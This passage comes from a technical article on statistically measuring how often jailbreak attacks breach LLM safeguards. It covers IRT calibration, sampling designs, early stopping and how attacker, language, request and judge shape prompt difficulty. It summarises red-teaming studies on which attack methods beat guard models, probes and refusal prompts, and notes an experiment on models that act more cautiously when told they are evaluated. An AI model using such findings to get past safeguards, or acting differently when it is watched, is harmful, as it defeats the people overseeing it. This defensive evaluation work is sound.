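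An experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues resembles a safeguard test, although they designed it to detect models that behave differently under evaluation. The system prompt told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When this instruction applied to every request, the estimated θ rose by a median of 1.69. When it applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only to requests containing a trigger phrase, θ rose by 0.24 to 0.35. A narrow safeguard could therefore appear to have little effect on this scale even if it fixed the model's worst weakness.

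A person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a system's pattern of responses is given its θ, can help detect this problem. In the same experiment, a threshold that flagged 10% of unmodified models also flagged 90% of runs where the instruction covered one category and 97% of runs with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of runs where the instruction covered everything. A developer could calculate the statistic for the protected chatbot. If the fit is poor, a single change in θ is a bad summary of what the safeguard does.

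Even when the model fits, θ is not a breach rate. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, notes that two models with equal accuracy can get different θ values if they fail on different questions. The two-parameter model weights each safe response by the prompt's discrimination. Preventing five breaches on prompts with a discrimination of 2 therefore raises θ more than preventing five on prompts with a discrimination of 0.5, although the attacker loses five harmful answers either way. The raw breach rate on a selected set doesn't estimate the rate in the target population either, because testers picked those prompts for their information. Estimating that rate requires sampling with known probabilities, which the next section covers.

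### Systems outside the calibrated range

A safeguard is supposed to make a system more robust than the ones before it, so prompts that suited earlier systems may be too easy to measure it precisely. For example, 25 prompts with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0 are ideal for an average model, but a protected chatbot with a θ of 3 responds safely to each of them 99.75% of the time. Their total information is only about 0.25, which reduces the standard error from 1.0 to 0.9. The chatbot will probably respond safely to all 25 prompts, and that result can't show whether its θ is 2 or 5.

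Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, describe this limit for their own scale, which they calibrated by running each prompt 40 times on each of nine models. They kept a prompt only if at least one of the nine passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. For a system outside the range of those nine, few prompts have a pass rate near 50%, so the estimate of θ is imprecise.

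Zhang and colleagues found the corresponding failure in practice. When they calibrated on weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones, most methods no longer beat the average of a random sample. The exception used a random sample to correct errors in predictions from earlier models, but its gains were modest.

Very high θ values also need careful reading. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of prompts, yet Spagliardi and colleagues' θ estimates for them ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. They present this range as extra resolution among the safest models, but the raw counts already show the difference. A model with a score of 0.957 breached on about 43 of 1,000 prompts, and one with 0.999 on about one. The logistic scale stretches that difference to nearly five units, and the safest model's position depends on a single breach.

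### When calibration pays for itself

Calibrating the company's 200 prompts on 100 models would take 20,000 trials, 50 times as many as its original test. A 25-prompt short test would save 350 trials each time, so it would take about 57 tests to save as many trials as the calibration used. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend IRT for benchmarks that testers will reuse across many models, and the full benchmark for one-off evaluations.

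Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their calibrations, so a developer using the same benchmarks could skip most of that work. They warn that new settings and future models will need their own calibration. A different judge, a higher temperature, or a classifier in front of the model would count as a new setting.

Adaptive testing also loses the benefit of pairing in a safeguard test, because the protected and unprotected chatbots differ in θ and so receive different prompts. A fixed short test keeps the pairing. A fixed set balanced by difficulty and kind of attack is more practical for a developer who wants to check dozens of successive versions of the same chatbot for changes. An occasional run of all 200 prompts in both arms can confirm that the short test still gives a similar effect.

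## Sampling strategies that save trials

To estimate the breach rate in the target population from a selected set of prompts, testers need to know which attacks each prompt represents and how likely they were to select it. This knowledge also lets them save trials by concentrating on the prompts that add most to the estimate's uncertainty, and they can save more by stopping once the answer is clear.

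### Where the prompts come from

A sampling frame is the list or process from which testers draw prompts. The company's frame might be a log of last year's suspicious messages, a public benchmark, or whatever its red teamers write. Testers can draw conclusions about the frame from a random sample, but they can't learn whether the frame resembles the target population by running more trials. Suppose the frame covers the kinds of attack that make up 80% of what users will send, and its breach rate is 10%. The breach rate for the whole population could be from 8%, if the missing kinds never breach, to 28%, if they always do.

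*Position* treats writing a test question as randomly drawing a question and then a wording for it. Benchmark writers control the choice of questions, but they don't know how often people use each wording, and they usually write only one per question. Red teams have the same problem when they pick harmful requests from a list and word the prompts themselves.

The instructions that red teamers receive affect how they word their attacks. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found 13 ways in which instructions differ, such as their length and whether they define harm. They then took real instructions from Anthropic, Meta and three other organisations and had a language model rewrite each of the five sets for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An attacker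 model produced 100 attacks from each version for each of five open models, and one AI judge scored the 20,812 usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples of attacks | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |
| Harm named broadly, more narrowly or very specifically | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |

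The breach rates for instructions with and without examples differ by as much as a safeguard that stops a third of all breaches would change the rate. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate (22.7%), but for physical harm and harm to autonomy, the rate fell as the instructions became more specific. In the study's statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of a breach by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as a typical change of target model (1.31).

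The evidence on specificity is the most reliable because the researchers varied it themselves. Examples and definitions were already in the five original documents, which also differ in other ways, so the gaps for those features may have other causes. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a stronger model as the attacker.

If the company's testers wrote new prompts for the protected chatbot under different instructions, the comparison would mix the effects of the instructions and the classifier. Running the same prompts in both arms avoids this, but the result still applies only to the kind of prompt the instructions encouraged. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions, or at least describing them, and add that an exercise can't show that a system is free of harms left out of its instructions.

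### Random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every prompt in the sampling frame has the same chance of selection. With one trial per prompt, the estimated breach rate has variance m(1 − m)/n, where m is the true breach rate and n is the number of prompts sampled. This design requires no prior knowledge of the prompts, but rare kinds of prompt seldom appear in the sample.

Suppose 95% of the attacks in the company's target population are ordinary ones that get past the classifier 1% of the time. The other 5% are of a kind that gets past it 40% of the time. The overall breach rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or 2.95%, and about two thirds of all breaches come from that 5% of attacks.

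Stratified sampling divides the prompts into groups, called strata, by harm category or type of attack. The testers run a chosen number of trials, n_h, in each stratum h and combine the results:

estimated breach rate = sum over strata of W_h × (share of trials in stratum h that breach)

W_h is the stratum's share of the target population. If p_h is its average breach probability, the variance of the estimate is

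sum over strata of W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the variance is smallest when n_h is proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation, W_h × √[p_h(1 − p_h)]. In the example, this product is 0.0945 for the ordinary attacks and 0.0245 for the vulnerable ones. The vulnerable stratum should therefore get 21% of the trials, about four times its share of the population. With 1,000 trials, the designs compare as follows:

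| Design | Ordinary trials | Vulnerable trials | Variance (millionths) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 950 | about 50 | 28.6 | 0.54 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to size | 950 | 50 | 21.4 | 0.46 points |
| Stratified, equal numbers | 500 | 500 | 19.1 | 0.44 points |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 794 | 206 | 14.2 | 0.38 points |
| Stratified, mostly vulnerable | 100 | 900 | 90.0 | 0.95 points |

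Neyman's allocation halves the variance, so a simple random sample would need about 2,020 trials to be as precise. The company would expect about 8 breaches among the 794 ordinary trials and 82 among the 206 vulnerable ones. The raw breach rate in this sample is 9%, three times the true rate, because the vulnerable attacks are overrepresented. The weighted formula corrects for this and gives 2.95%.

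The last row shows the risk of oversampling too much. With only 100 ordinary trials, one breach among them adds almost a percentage point to the estimate, and the variance is three times that of a simple random sample.

The weights W_h must also be accurate. If the vulnerable attacks make up 8% of the population instead of 5%, the true breach rate is 4.1%. The estimate would then be 1.2 points too low, about three times its standard error, and more trials wouldn't correct the error.

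Some strata also cost more to test. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) adjusts for this by dividing each stratum's product by the square root of its cost per trial. If the vulnerable attacks were long conversations that cost four times as much to run, their best share of the trials would fall from 21% to 11%.

If testers measure the safeguard effect with a paired design, the standard deviation in Neyman's rule should be that of the paired difference. They can estimate it from the pilot they run to plan the test.

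### When testers have to guess the allocation

Neyman's rule requires the breach rates that the test is meant to measure. Testers can estimate them with a pilot, but small pilots are unreliable. If the company runs ten trials in each stratum, the ordinary stratum has a 90% chance of showing no breaches. If it shows none, its estimated standard deviation is zero, and the rule allocates all the remaining trials to the vulnerable stratum. The final estimate would be about 2.0%, with a margin of error of only about 0.15 percentage points, and the true rate of 2.95% would lie far outside the interval.

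A simple fix is to treat the pilot results as slightly more varied than they were. The procedure in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), designed for people checking AI outputs, adds half a success and half a failure to each stratum's pilot results. Zero breaches in ten trials then counts as a rate of 4.5%. If the vulnerable stratum shows four breaches in ten, it gets about 11% of the trials. This is only about half of the ideal share, but the variance is within 10% of the minimum.

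Morikawa and colleagues update the allocation after every trial. For each stratum, their method randomly draws a plausible variance from a range that is wider when the stratum has fewer observations. It then runs the next trial in the stratum where, given the drawn variances, one more trial would improve precision most. On a set of online comments, its average squared error was 7% to 14% lower than that of equal allocation. Rules that treated the pilot's variance estimates as exact sometimes had errors more than ten times as large as the ideal allocation's. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a small pilot can make Neyman's rule less efficient than equal allocation.

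Another option is to predict the variances with a smaller model. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small language model to group exam questions and predict which groups a larger model would find most uncertain. This allocation cut the average squared error to 84% of that of a simple random sample, compared with 91% when the trials were divided equally between the groups. Both gains are much smaller than in the example above, where the strata differ sharply.

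Favouring prompts where a judge is uncertain can give a less precise estimate than sampling at random. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used 5,000 chatbot prompts, each with four candidate responses, to estimate how much better an AI judge's picks were than random picks when only some prompts had reference scores. One design favoured prompts where the judge's top two scores were close. Its estimate had 20% more variance than one from a random sample when a quarter of the prompts got reference scores, and twice the variance when half did.

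An ideal allocation, based on how much the reference scores actually varied, cut the variance by 45% and 77%, but no tester could use it because it requires the scores in advance. The judge's margins were a poor substitute because the reference scores varied slightly more where the margin was wide, while the design assumed they would vary more where it was narrow. The best signal Landesberg found explained only 2.5% of the variance that the allocation needed to predict, and the paper recommends random sampling.

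The experiment used one judge to measure the quality of ordinary responses, so a safety judge might do better. A red team can test this by labelling a random sample and checking whether breaches are more common where the judge is unsure.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each prompt its own chance of selection. Let w_i be the prompt's frequency in the target population and q_i the probability that testers select it on a given draw. Each breach then counts as w_i/q_i, and the estimate is the average over all n trials, with safe responses counting as zero:

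estimated breach rate = (1/n) × sum over breaches of w_i / q_i

If testers select a prompt four times as often as it occurs in the population, each breach it produces counts a quarter as much. Suppose prompt i makes up a share w_i of the population, is selected with probability q_i, and breaches with probability p_i. Each breach is weighted by w_i/q_i, so the prompt's expected contribution is q_i × (w_i/q_i) × p_i = w_i × p_i. This doesn't depend on q_i, so the estimate is right on average as long as q_i is above zero for every prompt that can breach. The variance is smallest when q_i is proportional to w_i × √p_i, so testers need a score that predicts which prompts will breach.

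An inaccurate score can make the estimate much worse. If it wrongly rates a kind of prompt as nearly safe, testers might select that kind at a hundredth of its natural frequency. Each breach found there then counts as 100. Most test sets will contain no such breach and give too low a rate, and a few will contain one and give a rate that is far too high.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) limit this risk when they estimate how often automated control systems fail in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They draw a share α of the samples from the region where failures seem likely and the rest from the ordinary population. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), so if half the trials come from the ordinary population, no breach has a weight above 2.

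Weighted results aren't yes-or-no outcomes, so the usual binomial confidence bounds don't apply. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement that depends on the measured variance and the largest possible weight. In their simulation of a car braking behind another, their bound approached the true failure rate faster than the binomial bound as the sample grew. It suits large tests better than small ones. After 200 trials without a breach and with a maximum weight of 2, its upper 95% limit is 8.7%, compared with 1.5% for a simple random sample.

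Testers can also combine the two methods by using importance sampling within each stratum. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, did this to estimate the error rates of six classifiers with a limited number of human labels. The table shows the number of labels a simple random sample would need, divided by the number the design would need for the same precision. A ratio below 1 means the design would need more labels than simple random sampling.

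| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The gains were largest where errors were rare, as they are for a company with a strong safeguard. Combining the methods also improved the breast cancer estimate, where importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling. The combination wasn't always better than importance sampling alone. On another set of digits, with 80 labels, importance sampling alone scored 3.44 and the combination 2.20, and on the proprietary data with 2,500 labels the two were about equal. These configurations were selected from a larger set of trials, so a tester who can't try several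 is likely to gain less. The classifiers also supplied a confidence score for every case, and red teams may not have an equally good predictor of breaches.

### Very rare breaches

Importance sampling can also make the responses to a single prompt more informative. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it picked the most likely word at every step, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random samples.

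The researchers avoided running 10,000 samples per request by sampling from a modified, less safe version of each model. They weighted each harmful response by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the modified one. This matched the results of plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. At that rate, plain sampling would have a 5% chance of finding a single harmful response in 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals and word probabilities, which developers have but outside testers usually lack. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that leaves the model unmodified and generates more continuations of the partial responses that seem likely to become harmful.

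Other methods estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. Testers can treat a 1-in-100,000 event as the last of five stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before. They estimate these chances separately and multiply them. With 20,000 samples per stage, this takes about 100,000 samples, whereas plain sampling would take about 10 million for a typical error of 10%.

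To define the stages, testers need a score for how close a response is to a breach. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, take it from the internal representations of Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe. At each stage they keep the tenth of the samples with the highest scores and generate more like them. The high-scoring region doesn't exactly match the judge's breaches, so they multiply its estimated probability by a correction from labelled data:

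breach rate = probability of a high score × (share of high scorers that are breaches) / (share of breaches that score high)

The researchers tested the method on jailbreak attempts against Llama 3.1 8B. Its estimates were within 2.6% of reference values on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the result shows agreement only within that range. On a different style of attack, the old correction gave errors of about 42%. Refitting it on labelled examples of the new attacks reduced the errors to 2.9%, so a developer needs new labels whenever attackers change their methods.

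The test was also less demanding than the rare probabilities suggest. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the researchers made breaches rare by assuming that only a small share of users, such as 1 in 1,000, are attackers. If that share is known, a tester could estimate the success rate with a typical relative error of 10% from an ordinary sample of 300 to 1,900 attacks, then multiply it by the share of attackers. The cascade would be more useful where the attacks themselves almost never work.

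Wang and colleagues also prove that, with 95% confidence, the estimate stays below 20 times the true probability at every stage. This limits how far the method can overestimate a risk, but a developer claiming that a system is safe needs a limit on how far the method can underestimate the risk.

### Stopping early

Testers who check an ordinary significance test as results come in, and stop as soon as the safeguard's effect is significant, raise their rate of false alarms. If the company's classifier had no effect and the company checked for significance at the 5% level five times, at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14%. With ten checks it would be about 19%, and with 100 about 37%.

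One solution is to fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one. For five checks, a threshold of about 1.6% keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) contrasts such plans with anytime-valid methods, which let testers check after every trial and stop for any reason.

Some anytime-valid tests work like a bet. *AdapBench* (2026), a tool for measuring changes in software speed, uses this approach, which also suits a paired safeguard test. The company starts with an imaginary stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 1.3 whenever a prompt breaches only without the classifier, and by 0.7 whenever one breaches only with it. Pairs with the same outcome in both arms leave the stake unchanged. If the classifier has no effect, the two kinds of breach are equally likely, so the stake stays the same on average. Ville's inequality then implies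 that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The company can therefore stop and declare an effect as soon as the stake reaches 20, however often it has checked the results.

The savings are largest when the effect is bigger than the company planned for. Suppose outcomes differ on 38% of prompts, as in the company's test, and the company wants to detect a drop of 10 points. A fixed test with 80% power needs 290 prompts, or 580 trials. If the true drop is 30 points, the betting test stops after about 42 prompts on average, or 84 trials. If the true drop is only 10 points, the company must be willing to run roughly a fifth more prompts than the fixed test to keep the same power.

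Stopping early leaves the size of the effect uncertain. After 42 prompts the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, compared with 3.8 after 200. The measured effect also tends to be too large, because the test stops when the results look good. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this, so testers should publish a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with, say, a 95% probability that all of them contain the true effect.

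A simple version in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) adds and subtracts this margin after n trials:

margin = √[ln(2 × log₂(2n) / 0.05) / (2n)]

For a single arm with 200 trials, the margin is 12 percentage points, compared with about 7 for an ordinary interval around a 40% breach rate. A cruder formula in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a margin of 19 points.

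These formulas allow for the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, so they are very inefficient for rare breaches. To certify a breach rate below 2%, the first formula needs about 7,900 trials without a breach, whereas a fixed test needs 149. A betting test needs far fewer trials than the first formula. The company could bet on a breach rate of 0.5% against one of 2% by multiplying its stake by 0.995/0.98 after each safe response and by 0.25 after each breach. The stake reaches 20 after 198 clean trials, and each breach adds about 90 trials. Unlike the fixed plan for 149 clean trials, this test can continue after a breach.

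Early stopping also requires running the tests in random order. If testers work through the list one harm category at a time, stopping early covers only the first few categories. Variants of the same template also invalidate the stopping rule, because several related breaches in a row would raise the stake as though they were independent evidence.

### Searching for breaches and estimating their rate

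A red team that wants to find weaknesses should try more of the types of attack that have already worked. This is a good way to find breaches, but the success rate then mainly reflects which attacks the team chose. Dietrich and colleagues draw the same distinction for control systems, between methods that search for individual failures and methods that estimate how often failures occur.

In the earlier example, suppose the testers try 20 prompts from each stratum, see that one breaches the safeguard far more often, and use the other 960 trials on it. They should expect a raw breach rate of about 39%, although the true rate is 2.95%. Weighting the strata correctly removes most of the error, but the ordinary attacks have only 20 trials, so the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points.

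A team can search for breaches and estimate the overall breach rate at the same time if it keeps some randomness in its sampling and records the selection probabilities. Suppose each trial has an 80% chance of coming from the vulnerable stratum and a 20% chance of being a random draw from the whole population. The chance of a vulnerable prompt is then 81% (80% plus 5% of 20%), and the chance of an ordinary one is 19%. The team weights each breach by its stratum's share of the population divided by that stratum's share of the trials, which is 0.05/0.81, or 0.06, for a vulnerable prompt and 0.95/0.19, or 5, for an ordinary one. In 1,000 trials the team would find about 326 breaches, compared with about 30 in a simple random sample. The weighted estimate is still right on average, but its standard error is 0.69 percentage points, compared with 0.54 for a simple random sample.

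The sampling probabilities can change in response to earlier results, as long as the testers set and record them before each trial. They need this record to calculate the weights afterwards. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives confidence sequences for a similar problem, in which both the choice of what to test next and the decision to stop depend on past results. Collecting the successful prompts into the next test set inflates the baseline, another bias that a later section covers.

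Skilled human attackers can't usually say how likely they were to try a particular prompt, so their success rate doesn't estimate the rate in the target population. But if they find a kind of attack that the classifier handles badly, the company can improve its estimate by making that kind a new stratum, estimating its share of real attacks from logs, and sampling it at a known rate.

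## What a prompt's difficulty depends on

Stratified and importance sampling save trials only if testers can predict which prompts will breach the safeguard. The prediction usually comes from an earlier test, which may have used a different model, attacker or judge. If the new setup makes every prompt harder or easier by about the same amount, the old ranking of prompts still holds, and rerunning a few of them shows how much the breach rates have changed. If it affects some prompts much more than others, the old ranking is misleading and testers have to measure the prompts again.

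### The model and its safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether seven safeguards fail on the same harmful requests. They took 100 requests from a public benchmark and protected Vicuna, an older open model that is easy to breach, with one safeguard at a time. Two safeguards were filters that look for unusual text, and two were probes that read the model's internal activations. The others were a guard model (a separate language model that classifies prompts and responses), a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that runs several altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. For each request, an attack program wrote a new prompt against each safeguard and another against the unprotected model. The researchers ran the attack three times with different random seeds, which gave 300 attempts per safeguard.

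They then correlated the results for each pair of safeguards. The correlation is 1 if exactly the same requests get past both and 0 if the two sets of breaches are unrelated. It averaged 0.585 across the 15 pairs without the guard model, which looks like evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

But two runs of the attack on the unprotected model had an average correlation of only 0.62. At Vicuna's breach rate of 74%, that means about 15 of the 100 requests changed outcome from one run to the next. Most of this variation came from the attack rather than the judge, whose verdicts had a correlation of 0.926 when it scored the same responses twice. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.026 above the 0.62 average, which is within the range of the three estimates behind that average (0.564 to 0.658). So the experiment provides no evidence that any two safeguards' failures are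 more correlated than the breaches in two runs against the unprotected model.

Most of the correlation between safeguards comes from the difficulty of the requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request breached the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. On Vicuna, testers can therefore use how often a request breaches the unprotected model to predict fairly well whether it will get past a weak safeguard.

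The prediction is worse on Llama 2, which refuses far more readily. The attack breached the unprotected model on about 15 requests in 100, and controlling for difficulty removed only 34% of the correlation. The three pairs of runs without a safeguard had correlations of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. Three runs with so few breaches measure each request's difficulty poorly, so part of the fall from 71% to 34% is probably noise. The same noise makes difficulty ratings from a robust model unreliable.

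Only the guard model seemed to be a strong safeguard, cutting Vicuna's breach rate from 74% to 3%. The researchers then tried a second attack, in which a language model reads the chatbot's reply and rewrites its own prompt. This attack evaluated a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first attack.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | Breach rate, first attack | Breach rate, second attack |
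|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Majority vote over altered copies | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

Against the first attack, the guard model stops 96% of breaches and the system prompt stops none. Against the second, the system prompt stops two thirds. The guard model allows 58 breaches in 300 attempts, compared with 67 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second attack's small budget may explain why it succeeds less often overall, but not why it does better than the first attack against the guard model. A developer who tested with only one of these attacks would choose the wrong safeguard against the other.

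Both attacks adapted to each safeguard, so the rates in a column come from different prompts. Even with identical prompts, a safeguard's effect can depend on the model. On the prompts written for the unprotected models, the majority vote lowered Vicuna's breach rate from 76% to 54%, but Llama 2's went from 15% to 17%.

A high block rate can also reflect weak prompts. One of the probes blocked 30 of 800 attack prompts on Vicuna and 514 of 800 on Llama 2. But nearly all the prompts it blocked on Llama 2 would have failed anyway, so the breaches with and without the probe had a correlation of 0.965.

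### Language

Translating a request creates a new prompt, which may be harder or easier for the system to handle safely. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 315 harmful requests in ten languages. The study tested 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, each a model with a particular randomness setting. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, for a total of 1.9 million responses.

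Their analysis adds three language terms to the two-parameter IRT model. The chance that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where

x = a_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (b_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]

As before, θ_j is the model's robustness, a_i is the prompt's discrimination and b_i is its difficulty, here measured in English. The term δ_jL is how much more or less robust the model is in language L. The term γ_L shifts the difficulty of every prompt in that language, and τ_iL is the gap specific to one prompt. All three language terms are zero in English.

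Suppose a model has a θ of 1 and a prompt has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0. The prompt breaches 12% of the time in English. In a language that adds 0.3 to the difficulty of every prompt, it breaches 20% of the time. If it also has a prompt-specific gap of 1 in that language, it breaches 65% of the time.

Exam designers call a prompt-specific gap "differential item functioning", meaning that test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering the same question correctly. For example, an arithmetic problem about cricket scores may be harder for students who have never seen the game than for students who have, even if both groups are equally good at arithmetic.

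Testing for such gaps requires a fixed point of comparison. If every prompt breaches more often in Swahili, the results alone can't show whether the prompts became harder to resist or the models became less robust. Testers therefore look for anchors, prompts that behave alike in every group, and measure the other prompts against them.

Zhang and colleagues first dropped prompts with under 5% or over 95% safe responses, since those carry little information. For each remaining prompt, they compared the curve fitted to the English results with the curve for each other language. Their statistic, Lord's chi-square, squares the difference between two estimates and divides it by the uncertainty. For difficulty alone it is

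(b_L − b_English)² / (variance of the b_L estimate + variance of the b_English estimate)

The full version compares difficulty and discrimination together. A large value means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers averaged the values across languages and used the 40 prompts with the lowest averages as anchors. For the other 275 prompts, the fitting method shrank each gap towards zero unless the data clearly supported a larger one.

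The prompt-specific gap was larger than the general shift for 44% of these prompts in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Gaps were most common for prompts about weapons and physical crimes such as theft. Some came from bad translations, including one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps and thought that 12 involved a concept or tone that did not carry over to the other culture.

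Whether a language raises or lowers the breach rate also depends on the model. Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest breach rate in English, although researchers often assume that safeguards are weakest in languages with little training text. Across the Grok configurations, the breach rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the request explains little of this gap, since only 2.2% of the audited Grok responses showed incomprehension.

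The IRT model of how difficulty varies by language predicted held-out results well when the researchers hid a random fifth of the data. It rated a safe result as more likely to be safe than an unsafe one 94% of the time with the prompt-specific gaps and 89% without them. When the researchers hid a whole family of models, however, each prompt's breach rate in the relevant language predicted results better than the IRT model did (86% against 83% on the same measure).

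The list of unusual prompts also depends on the reference language. When the researchers replaced English with each of the other nine languages in turn, two lists of the 100 largest gaps typically shared about 55 prompts. Differential item functioning is common outside safety tests too. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), between 34% and 63% of the 187 mathematics questions tested behaved significantly differently than in English, depending on the language.

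The same method could find prompts that a safeguard affects unusually strongly or weakly, but it requires results from many models with and without the safeguard. A company with one chatbot can compare each prompt's breach rates but can't fit the curves.

### The attacker

A test set often starts as a list of requests, which an attacker then turns into prompts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) measured how much the attacker's ability matters. The researchers used language models as attackers against 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker tried four published methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and the researchers kept the highest success rate for each pairing. They measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

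The capability gap is the log-odds of the attacker's exam score minus the log-odds of the target's. For a typical target, the researchers found

log-odds of attack success = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

By this formula, an attacker with the same score as its target breaches about 31% of requests. If the attacker scores 62% and the target 38%, the rate is 71%, and if the scores are reversed, it is 8%. The requests are the same in all three cases, but detecting a safeguard that halves the breach rate would take about 110 requests per arm with the equal attacker, 27 with the stronger one and 570 with the weaker one.

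Exam scores are only a rough measure of how hard a model is to attack. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores predicted, and the researchers left them out when fitting the overall trend. They suggest these models' safety training is responsible, and note that Llama 2 also refuses some harmless requests. Llama 2 is the robust model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment and the target in several other studies, so prompt difficulty measured on it may be a poor guide to difficulty on other models.

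Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red teamers will succeed less often as models improve. They assign a person an exam score of 89.8%, and the formula then gives a success rate of about 11% against a model that scores 95%. The forecast is shaky because it assumes a person's skill at attacking matches their exam score. Human skill still mattered in FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard tests, where an experienced red teamer's attack methods worked far more often than randomly assembled ones.

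Difficulty depends on the attack method, even when the attacker stays the same. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for attacks that encoded the text or made small surface changes to it. A single method can also have many settings, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) found that success rates varied substantially across them. The paper recommends reporting the distribution of rates across settings. Two prompt sets made with the same method but different settings may therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

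### The request

Some requests are harder for a safeguard to block than others, even when they concern the same kind of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic paid outside red teamers to get past classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a breach if it earned at least half the marks that a model without safeguards earned on the same marking scheme. Only four of the submitted reports breached the safeguards on the most resistant question, while more than 30 did so on the easiest.

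With only ten questions, the choice of questions can therefore change the overall result considerably. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that an attacker would need answered. The marking scheme may also explain part of the variation. The most successful red teamers mostly either reworded questions until they seemed harmless or obtained very long answers that collected marks, so a question may have been easy to breach because its marking scheme was easy to satisfy.

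*Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's January 2026 follow-up, used eight questions and did not publish results for each one. Between the earlier and later tests, Anthropic replaced four of the questions, raised the top reward and gave red teamers the old questions and marking schemes to practise on. Red teamers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to an earlier system and 5 in 569,000 queries to a later one, which are nearly equal rates. Because half the questions were new, the similar rates don't show that the systems are equally robust, and the counts are too small to rule out a severalfold difference.

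Maple and colleagues found that a request's difficulty when asked plainly can be a poor guide to its difficulty under attack. Across eleven categories of harm, the rate of unsafe responses to plain requests ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, the range for the same requests narrowed to between 14.78% and 22.66%. The researchers suggest that attacks have the most refusals to overcome in the categories that models refuse most often. A tester who drops violent-crime requests because they almost never produce unsafe responses in a pilot without attacks would therefore lose prompts that are useful under attack.

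### The judge

The choice of judge can change which prompts seem difficult, as well as the overall success rate. Nguyen and colleagues' keyword rule and language-model judge disagreed sharply about translated requests. They also used a third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The table gives average success rates over the three models they attacked.

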